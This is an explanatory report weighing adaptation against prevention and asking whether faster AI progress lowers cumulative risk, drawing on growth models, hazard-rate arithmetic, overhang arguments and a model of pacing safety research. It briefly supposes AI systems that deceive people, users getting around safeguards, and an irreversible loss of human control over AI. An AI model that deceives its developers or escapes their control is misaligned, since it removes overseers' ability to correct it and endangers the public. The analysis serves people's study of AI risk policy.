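# Does faster AI progress reduce risk? Adaptation versus prevention

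## What adaptation and prevention mean, and how the argument for speed runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when people misuse it, when it malfunctions, and possibly when its developers lose control of it. Societies can respond in two ways. Prevention stops or delays a dangerous capability, or limits who has it. Adaptation leaves the capability in place and reduces the harm that follows. Some technologists and economists argue that a richer and more technically capable society protects itself better, so faster AI progress lowers total risk and reduces the need for prevention. Others, including many people who work on adaptation, think very fast progress would make adaptation fail.

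Climate policy has long made the same distinction, using the terms "mitigation" and "adaptation". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines both in *Annex I*, the glossary of its Sixth Assessment synthesis report. Mitigation is human action to cut greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks that absorb them. Adaptation is adjusting to the actual or expected climate to limit harm or exploit opportunities, for example by building flood defences. People who write about AI often use "mitigation" for any measure that lowers risk, including adaptation, so "prevention" is a clearer term for the AI debate.

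### One misuse case from start to finish

Spear phishing is fraud that uses a message written for one recipient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example to trace how an AI capability leads to harm in five steps. Policymakers can act just before each step.

| Step | What happens | What can act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages | Prevention: leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse harmful requests |
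| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users | Prevention: release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the terms of service |
| Use | A criminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Adaptation by avoiding: make staff names and contact details hard to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's files | Adaptation by defending: train staff, flag suspect emails, let very few people open sensitive files |
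| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Adaptation by remedying: keep false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files mislead |

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Faster progress raises the capability and may put it into more hands, so total harm can rise even when adaptation works. Suppose that better filters and staff training cut the harm done by each criminal with an AI phishing tool by a third, while faster progress doubles the number of criminals who have one. Total harm still rises by a third. A record of successful adaptation is therefore not enough to show that speed is safe, because one also has to know whether adaptation reduced harm by more than faster progress increased it.

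The distinction between prevention and adaptation can surprise newcomers. Companies that make synthetic DNA may stop an attack before it starts by checking orders for dangerous sequences, but this counts as adaptation because it does nothing to the AI model. Staged release counts as prevention, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt.

Adaptation is harder to separate from prevention in the case of loss of control, where the threat is that institutions hand high-stakes decisions to AI systems that humans can no longer oversee. One defence that Bernardi and colleagues list is making sure that AI systems act as people wish. This is work on the system itself, so it counts as prevention by their own definition.

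### Adaptation as a cycle

Adaptation is a repeating job, and Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work.

The measurements then inform the next round. For spear phishing, a security agency might test how well new models write such messages and estimate when criminals will have those models. It might then compare spam filters with staff training, roll out the better option, and count the break-ins that still succeed.

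Each round of adaptation takes time. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can put solutions in place. Early warning helps institutions prepare. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure against cyberattack because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

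Adaptive capacity is the money, knowledge, institutions and technology that a society could use to adapt, whether or not it uses them. The IPCC's *Glossary* for its report on climate impacts defines it similarly, as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences. Resilience here means a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, though Bernardi's group uses the word more narrowly, for the capacity to carry out the three-step cycle. Adaptive capacity doesn't guarantee resilience. A hospital that has the money for offline backups but hasn't made any has adaptive capacity, but it will still lose its records in an attack.

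### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The case for speed depends on how risk adds up over time. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period of length T, and it fixes the probability of getting through that period:

$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{probability of survival} = e^{-H}$$

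If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year over a dangerous period of ten years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If faster progress doubles the hazard rate to 4 percent a year but cuts the period to four years, H falls to 0.16 and the chance of catastrophe to about 15 percent. The period as a whole is then safer, even though each year in it is more dangerous. If the period shrinks only to six years, H is 0.24 and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 21 percent. The break-even point is five years, because doubling the hazard rate and halving the period leaves H at 0.2.

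When risks are large, the probability of catastrophe is not proportional to H. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, uses a baseline of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during a period of very fast progress, which corresponds to a cumulative risk H of about 1.39. Halving H would lower the chance to 50 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from the same 75 percent, a figure associated with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both papers use the number as an input to their calculations, so it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

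### Three claims that people run together

Debates about speed and resilience tend to mix three claims:

- Adaptation is worth funding.
- Adaptation can replace prevention.
- Developers should speed up AI progress, because progress brings adaptation.

This report does not dispute the claim about funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes incident response and resilience as necessary for managing AI risk in the long term, "particularly when prevention is difficult". Prevention tends to get more difficult because a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has built it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users also find ways around safeguards,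 and thieves may steal a model. Even preventive measures that work can block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, makes it less useful to students as well as terrorists. These are reasons to add adaptation to prevention, which is all that Bernardi and colleagues' paper concludes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, come closer to claiming that adaptation can replace prevention. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". But their 2026 essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that some checks before release could help by giving defenders more time.

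Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that faster AI development makes AI safer. Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer* summarises a 2023 interview in which Huang wanted development to accelerate "as fast as possible" because "safety requires technology", and pointed to how much safer cars have become. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* reports that by July 2026 Huang was telling policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised, and saying that scaring workers and companies away from the technology was a greater danger. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train AI, so Huang has a financial interest in faster AI development.

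*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the Bernardi paper, also uses the car example. The example supports the idea that total harm can fall while exposure rises, but only after decades of rising harm. Road deaths climbed as the number of vehicles grew and began to fall only around 1970, while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones contributed to the fall. So did speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving, none of which comes automatically from better engineering.

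In *AI acceleration*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the policy writer James Pethokoukis develops the claim about speed more fully and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". He draws on the growth model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), in which the rate of technology growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". He also mentions a more cautious result by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, that even unlimited wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

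Someone can favour faster AI progress without wanting adaptation to replace prevention. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model, has also called for tighter security at AI laboratories and for a nonproliferation regime, which would keep the technology out of most hands. The opposite combination, support for adaptation over prevention but not for speed, is common among supporters of resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner opposes indefinite nonproliferation but favours limited delays, which leave more time to prepare between the forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She is also pessimistic about a world in which AI advances very quickly. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* advise policymakers to "promote diffusion", but wider use of AI is a separate goal from faster development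 of its most advanced systems, and a government could pursue one without the other.

### The argument for speed in five premises

Its advocates seldom lay the argument out in steps. A strong version needs five premises.

1. *Faster progress shortens the dangerous period.* Pethokoukis compares development to a ladder with dangerous rungs: if safe AI is ten steps away, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time at risk. This works for state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. It does not work for transition risk, which comes from the move to a new level. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that part of the risk depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes.

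2. *The wealth and capability that progress brings turn into protection.* Richer societies can pay for more safety, and better AI can find and repair software flaws. But money and tools are only adaptive capacity until somebody uses them. Pethokoukis grants as much when he writes that rich nations can solve problems as they arise, "assuming adequate governance".

3. *Protection arrives before the harm.* A repair that exists in a laboratory does nothing for a hospital that has not installed it. What counts is when the people at risk have the protection, compared with when attackers have the capability.

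4. *Protection neither creates new risk nor leaves large groups out.* A tool that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers. In climate policy, as the IPCC notes, adaptation can also shift risk, so that it falls for some populations and rises for others. An average may hide this.

5. *The harms are of a kind that can be adapted to.* The three-step cycle assumes that a society can take a loss, learn from it and do better in the next round. Car crashes fit that pattern. Human extinction does not, and a permanent loss of control over AI would not either. Toner leaves loss of control out of the case for adaptation, because people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves.

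The claim that speed reduces risk depends on all five conditions. The claim that adaptation can replace prevention depends on fewer, because a society could pay for protection with wealth it already has, without speeding up AI progress. The protection must still arrive in time and reach the people at risk without endangering others, and the harms must be ones people can recover from. These conditions may hold for one threat and fail for another, so someone could reasonably accept the argument for phishing and reject it for engineered pandemics.

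Two of the premises are also in tension. Faster progress leaves less time at each level of danger, and for the same reason it leaves less time for the cycle of forecasting, choosing defences and installing them. In the arithmetic above, the four-year period was safer than the ten-year one only because the hazard rate no more than doubled. If the rush left defences unfinished and the rate tripled, H would be 0.24 and the slower path would be safer.

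## Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

Most of the mathematics behind the first premise comes from one paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which has gone through several versions since Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019. The equations and simulation below come from the December 2024 full text unless another date is given. The often-quoted line that the safest growth rate is usually positive and may be high comes from the December 2025 abstract. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a January 2026 version for its separation of state risk from transition risk.

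All these versions concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They don't cover harms that a society can absorb, such as fraud.

### When risk depends only on the level of technology

Let A be the level of technology, a single number that rises over time, and suppose that the hazard rate λ depends only on A. A given level can include dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. λ is the net result of both.

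Technology passes through each level once, so one can add up cumulative risk, H, level by level instead of year by year. The time that society spends in a small range of levels, dA, is dA divided by the speed of progress there, Ȧ:

$$H = \int_0^\infty \lambda(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\lambda(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through a range of levels reduces the time spent at each level without changing the hazard rate there. H therefore falls, provided it was finite to begin with.

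Suppose that two dangerous levels lie ahead and each lasts ten years. The hazard rate is 1 percent a year at the first and 3 percent at the second, and after that the world is safe. H is then 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is 67 percent. At double speed, H falls to 0.2 and the chance of survival rises to 82 percent. After the first ten years, however, the fast path has accumulated more risk. It has already gone through both levels and accumulated 0.2, while the slow path has gone through only the first and accumulated 0.1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in slides for a 2025 conference that, in this setting, concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, but concern for long-run survival cannot.

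The speed-up has to last through the whole dangerous period. If society gets through the first level in five years but then stays at the second until year 20, H is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, which is higher than if it had never sped up. An appendix to the paper has a similar case, in which technology jumps ahead just before a long stagnation.

If the hazard rate never falls, or falls too slowly, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A temporary acceleration then doesn't change the chance of long-run survival, but a permanent one can. For example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 divided by A. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t, where t is time in years, H is infinite. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)², H is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90 percent.

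Stopping forever eventually leads to catastrophe in this model, because a constant hazard rate adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would eventually go wrong. This result is about unlimited time, but the risk can build slowly. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a permanent freeze would take almost 700 years to reduce the chance of survival to half, and a ten-year freeze would lower it by about one percentage point.

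### How wealth could make risk rise and then fall

So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who speeds up progress on this basis alone is acting on "blind hope". Their second model supplies an economic reason. Technology now sets the most that society could consume, and society chooses the share x that it actually consumes:

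$$C = A\,x, \qquad \lambda = \bar\lambda\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Society gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. It may ban risky production methods or pay for services such as pandemic detection, so x covers both prevention and adaptation.

Because the exponent α is positive, better technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. Because the exponent β is larger than α, society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its gains into safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate if x does not change. If society also halves x, consumption stays where it was and the hazard rate falls to half its original level.

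A planner chooses x at each moment to maximize expected welfare, and may discount the future heavily. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. Past some point, the planner starts to cut x and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve some economists have proposed for pollution as countries grow richer.

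Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, doubling somebody's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to about a third. The chance of long-run survival is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. The macroeconomic studies the paper cites suggest that it is. If γ is below 1, the planner lets the hazard rate settle at a constant level, and speeding up progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

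In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the Stern review of climate economics. The hazard rate peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent. If technology jumps forward by ten years overnight, that chance rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

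This large leap reduces cumulative risk by only 0.011, so a one-off risk of 1.1 percent from the leap itself would cancel the benefit. If today's hazard rate were higher, the gain would be proportionally larger.

Faster growth lowers risk in this model for two reasons besides the shorter time spent at each level. Society becomes rich enough to want strict safety rules sooner, and the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now. The rules eventually become very strict. With the simulation's values, the share x falls by 1.2 percent a year in the long run, halving about every 58 years, while consumption keeps growing at 0.8 percent. Anyone who uses the model to argue for speed is therefore also relying on a great deal of prevention. The authors say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that it does not support critics of heavy AI regulation,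 such as the investor Marc Andreessen, if those critics think x should never fall far below 1.

### Thorstad's objection and the reply

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines an earlier version of the model, published in 2020, in which consumption drives the risk and a separate safety sector reduces it. Thorstad thinks this fits climate change, where consumption produces emissions. But people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about rogue AI and engineered pathogens, and those dangers grow as technology advances. If technology drives the risk, slowing technological progress may be the way to reduce it.

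Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their current model is robust to the criticism, and they seem to be right about this. In the newer equation, the level of technology raises the hazard rate directly, and the inverted U still appears.

Thorstad has another objection that the new equation does not remove. Shifting people and money into safety may not reduce a risk by much with existing technology, and new safety technology can itself be dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth, which could also push one towards it. Some of the people most worried about extinction advise against developing such a system. The newer model excludes these cases by assuming that β is larger than α, so that giving up consumption always provides enough safety. If β is no larger than α, holding consumption steady does not lower the hazard rate, and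 catastrophe is unavoidable at any speed of growth unless consumption falls to zero.

### Risk from the step to new technology

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* (2024) traces the distinction between state risk and transition risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity waits without a defence. But natural hazards are too rare to justify faster progress by themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. The state risks that matter for this argument are human-made, such as the chance each year that somebody uses existing nuclear weapons.

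Transition risk could come from a virology experiment, or from switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent it by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. With x fixed at 1, cumulative risk becomes

$$H = \int \bar\lambda\, A^{\alpha}\, \dot A^{\,\zeta-1}\, dA$$

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. For example, if each of ten experiments has a 1 percent chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent, whether they take ten years or one. Chad Jones uses this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model of technology.

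If ζ is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, so going faster increases cumulative risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so cumulative risk doubles. This could happen if running experiments one after another lets researchers learn from each result before they start the next. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers cumulative risk.

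With the planner included, the answer depends on whether society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. Once it has, faster progress prompts a larger sacrifice and can lower risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. That result relies partly on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring for new diseases does this, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Until the sacrifices begin, about 25 years from now in the simulation, the dividing line remains ζ = 1.

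Most real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss the combination in a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. When the hazard is convex in speed, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The table illustrates this for two invented worlds with ζ = 2. Each cell gives cumulative risk and the chance of survival at speed s, measured relative to today's speed.

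| Speed s | Mostly state risk: H = 0.2/s + 0.05s | Mostly transition risk: H = 0.05/s + 0.2s |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.43 (65%) | 0.20 (82%) |
| Today's | 0.25 (78%) | 0.25 (78%) |
| Double | 0.20 (82%) | 0.43 (65%) |
| Four times | 0.25 (78%) | 0.81 (44%) |

The safest speed is twice today's speed in the first world and half today's speed in the second. Knowing only that the safest speed is above zero therefore doesn't tell anyone whether to speed up or slow down. 2PM doesn't account for this when it concludes that, because danger already exists, slowing technology usually raises the total chance of disaster.

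AI seems to involve both state risk and transition risk. The danger that criminals misuse a public model builds up month by month, whereas training a much more capable system is a step with unknown consequences. Gan models AI development with both risks and assumes that speed does not affect the risk of each step, so slowing down adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. On that assumption, slowing down reduces total risk only if people use the time to make later steps safer, which is the subject of the models of pacing AI research.

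### When protection does not speed up too

All these results treat technology as one number, so dangerous and protective inventions speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their first result holds only if everything that affects the hazard rate accelerates in perfect balance, and they give a counterexample.

Suppose that protection improves with calendar time, whatever happens to technology. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)⁻², so with unchanged technology it would fall to a hundredth of its starting value after nine years. Technology grows as (1 + t) to the power k, and a larger k means faster growth. A factor of 0.1, which is not in the original, gives convenient numbers:

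$$\lambda(t) = 0.1\,(1+t)^{k-2}, \qquad H = \int_0^\infty \lambda(t)\,dt = \frac{0.1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k<1$$

| k | Cumulative risk H | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 74% | 61% |
| 1 | infinite | 63% | 0 |
| 1.2 | infinite | 47% | 0 |

Increasing k from 0.5 to 0.8 raises cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts the chance of survival from 82 to 61 percent. At k = 1 or more, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time. At k = 1 it is still one half after about a thousand years, but a large drop comes within the first century.

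The hazard rate falls every year at both k = 0.8 and k = 0.5. It starts at 10 percent a year and after nine years is about 0.6 percent on the faster path and 0.3 percent on the slower one. People on the faster path would see the danger shrinking and might well conclude that their policy was working.

Faster progress increases risk here because society reaches each level of technology earlier, when its protection is weaker. If progress is twice as fast, society reaches each level in half the time. At the later levels, its protection is then only about a quarter as good, so the risk at each of those levels roughly doubles even though society spends half as long there.

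The counterexample applies to safeguards that take a roughly fixed number of years. Passing a law and training inspectors are likely examples. If AI speeds up this work as much as it speeds up dangerous research, the counterexample no longer holds.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes a case of this kind. Matt Clancy, an economist who studied science policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, imagines a philanthropist who pays for reforms that make scientific institutions work better. Biology advances faster, and terrorists learn to engineer deadly viruses sooner than they otherwise would. Meanwhile, AI is developing outside those institutions, at a pace the reforms do not affect, and would eventually have produced a defence. Because the reforms bring forward the attack but not the defence, many people die who would have lived if biology had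 advanced more slowly.

One response is to speed up only the protective technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that useful and harmful technology could be kept apart for long, and thought secrecy might last five years. Clancy answers that a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

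### Who chooses how much safety to buy

Policy does not respond to technology at all in the counterexample, while in the model with a planner it responds immediately and optimally. Real governments are somewhere in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could shrink or reverse the benefit of speed, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

There are signs that the world spends far too little on reducing existential risk. The paper cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on this. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion, roughly 700,000 times as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider Ord's figure a great underestimate of the sacrifice that matters in their model, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. But they also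 report a calculation by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. The spending would be about 0.06 percent of consumption, and it would cut the risk by at least 5 percent. A competent planner who believed those numbers would presumably be spending the money already.

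Thorstad argues that safety from extinction is a global public good, so every country benefits from it and would prefer the others to pay. Even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the global risk, and short election cycles discourage spending on the distant future. Growing richer does not remove these obstacles.

Rivalry may be even harder to overcome. When Aschenbrenner posted the first draft online as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Shulman objected that competition can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they are. A rich country may still build a weapon because it fears its neighbour. Companies face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single planner with firms that race to build artificial general intelligence and divide their resources between speed and safety. In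 this model, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but it may raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. Firms may use the extra resources to race, whereas a planner would use them for protection.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world where the risk from AI mounts and nobody mitigates it, so faster growth raises the hazard of extinction. In the planner's world, society starts spending on safety once it is rich enough, and faster growth brings that date forward. But if a capability that could end civilisation arrives before then, the spending comes too late. This is a serious worry for AI because it may give less warning than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation assumes. Technology in their simulation grows by a steady 2 percent a year, which gives the planner decades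 of warning.

### Forecasts of a dangerous period, and the price of being wrong

The best evidence Clancy could find on whether the hazard rate will eventually fall comes from a forecasting tournament. It brought together 170 people, about half specialists and half "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on short-range questions. They spent dozens of hours debating long-run risks. One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist gave this a 1.22 percent chance by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100.

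Taken at face value, the specialists' medians imply a risk of about 0.35 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.05 percent a year after that. This is the inverted U that the argument for speed relies on. The superforecasters' medians, 0.25, 1.5 and 4 percent, imply a nearly flat risk of 0.05 to 0.06 percent a year after 2030. The specialists' forecasts for natural pandemics also imply a lower yearly risk after 2050. The specialists may expect medicine to improve, or people may not raise their estimates enough when a question covers a longer period.

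Clancy mainly asks whether faster science is good on balance, which depends on its benefits as well as its dangers. Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, the benefits outweigh the dangers unless new technology raises annual mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points, or around 12 million deaths a year at today's population. The tournament forecasts are well below that.

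The answer changes when the possible end of civilisation is taken into account. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, somebody who accepts the specialists' forecasts and values the future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare should not want to accelerate science. Somebody who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts would reach the same conclusion only if they put an extremely high value on the distant future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

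## What would slowing down buy?

A slowdown prolongs exposure to state risk, so it makes AI safer only if people use the extra time to build enough protection to outweigh that added risk. Critics of delay have two main reasons to doubt this will happen. They think that progress held back now will return later as a faster jump, and that society learns to handle AI systems only by using them, so a delay also postpones the learning.

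### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused means for making AI more capable, such as chips that nobody is using for training or known methods that nobody has yet applied to the largest models. Chip factories keep running during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can use everything that has accumulated, and AI may advance in months as far as it otherwise would have in years. People would then have less time to adapt to each advance. Those who worry about this would rather developers use each improvement as it arrives.

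The claim can also be put in numbers. Suppose a discovery puts AI a year ahead of where it would otherwise be today. Dangerous AI may not arrive a full year sooner, because its arrival also depends on things the discovery hardly speeds up, such as chip production, investment and the training of researchers. Proponents consider half a year a plausible guess. Society then loses a year of early time but gains half a year of later time, when AI is more capable. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety as an early one, the gain and the loss cancel out.

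More generally, let r be the fraction of a lost early year that is regained later, and v the value of a later year relative to an early one. Speeding up by a year is worthwhile only if rv is greater than 1. If r is 0.5, a later year has to be worth more than two early ones, and if r is 0.2, more than five. Nobody has measured either r or v.

There are good reasons to think v is greater than 1. Researchers can study deception directly once models can deceive, and governments and companies spend more on safety as the danger gets closer. The value of r is less certain. If chips and investment set the pace, progress slows after an early advance, and much of the lost time is regained. If discoveries arrive independently, an early one brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, and none of the lost time is regained. An impressive system may also attract money and researchers to the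 field, and dangerous AI could then arrive more than a year sooner.

Even with favourable numbers, the argument does not support faster progress at every date. On this argument, time is most valuable close to the danger, and once dangerous systems are near, time lost to faster progress cannot be regained later. Some proponents think faster progress became harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. They use the argument mainly to say that accelerating AI does less harm than it seems to.

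The value of slowing down also depends on whether a fast jump is more dangerous than a slow climb. Gan considers a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start of a dangerous period, while its chips accumulate and its safety research achieves nothing. This overhang lets the lab advance faster afterwards than it otherwise would have, so it spends less time with each dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the lab instead pauses after month 12.8 of an 18-month period, the risk rises, because the model it holds during the pause is already more dangerous.

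These results assume that transition risk per month rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that (ζ > 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation), the rapid catch-up after a pause could add more risk than the pause removes.

### Learning by release

The second argument starts from the premise that it is hard to write good rules for a system nobody has used. Fraudsters, teachers and doctors find uses that no developer tested for, and defenders learn which ones matter by watching what happens. On this view, companies should release systems early, while mistakes still do little harm, and improve them in small steps. If developers hold back several generations of systems, the public will eventually get years of progress at once.

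In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says he thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He believes researchers learn a great deal from today's models, and now wants to slow down.

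Economic models support different paces of adoption, depending on where learning comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to Gan's paper on risk ceilings, cites two. In a 2025 model by Gans, people learn by adopting a technology, which generally favours faster adoption. In a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about the risks over time, and adoption is gradual.

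The fact that people learn from released AI systems is a better argument for small steps than for speed. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every six months and a school system needs two years to change its exams. The exams will always be four generations behind, or eight if generations arrive every three months. Companies could also keep releasing products built on existing models while they slowed work on the next ones. Some learning doesn't require a public release, since outside evaluators can study a model inside the company that built it. Learning by experience doesn't help with accidents that nobody can recover from.

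### How safety research uses the time

Gan tries to estimate how much a month of delay could reduce the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model follows one lab from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

At full speed, the lab uses 45 percent of its computing power, or compute, to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up capability research. As a result, capability rises slowly for about a year and then accelerates, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months.

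Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of the current model and every later one:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}, \qquad \dot S = \sigma\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state risk per month, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The share of compute used for safety research is s, and σ is the knowledge gained per month when that share is the usual 5 percent. Half of that knowledge comes without dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of s, so putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

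If safety research achieves nothing (σ = 0), slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan looks at a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes researchers work with models that are 21 months old. It slows progress most near the end, when the lab's models are most dangerous, and raises the chance by 16.8 points.

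### A risk ceiling and a deadline

The regulator in the model wants to keep two promises. One is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The other is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. The two promises can conflict:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average.
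2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months to comply.
4. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay.

The regulator may need the time that seems to be spare, because it doesn't know how productive safety research will be. If the research produces less than 57 percent of the assumed knowledge per month, 30 months are not enough and no plan can fulfill both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model.

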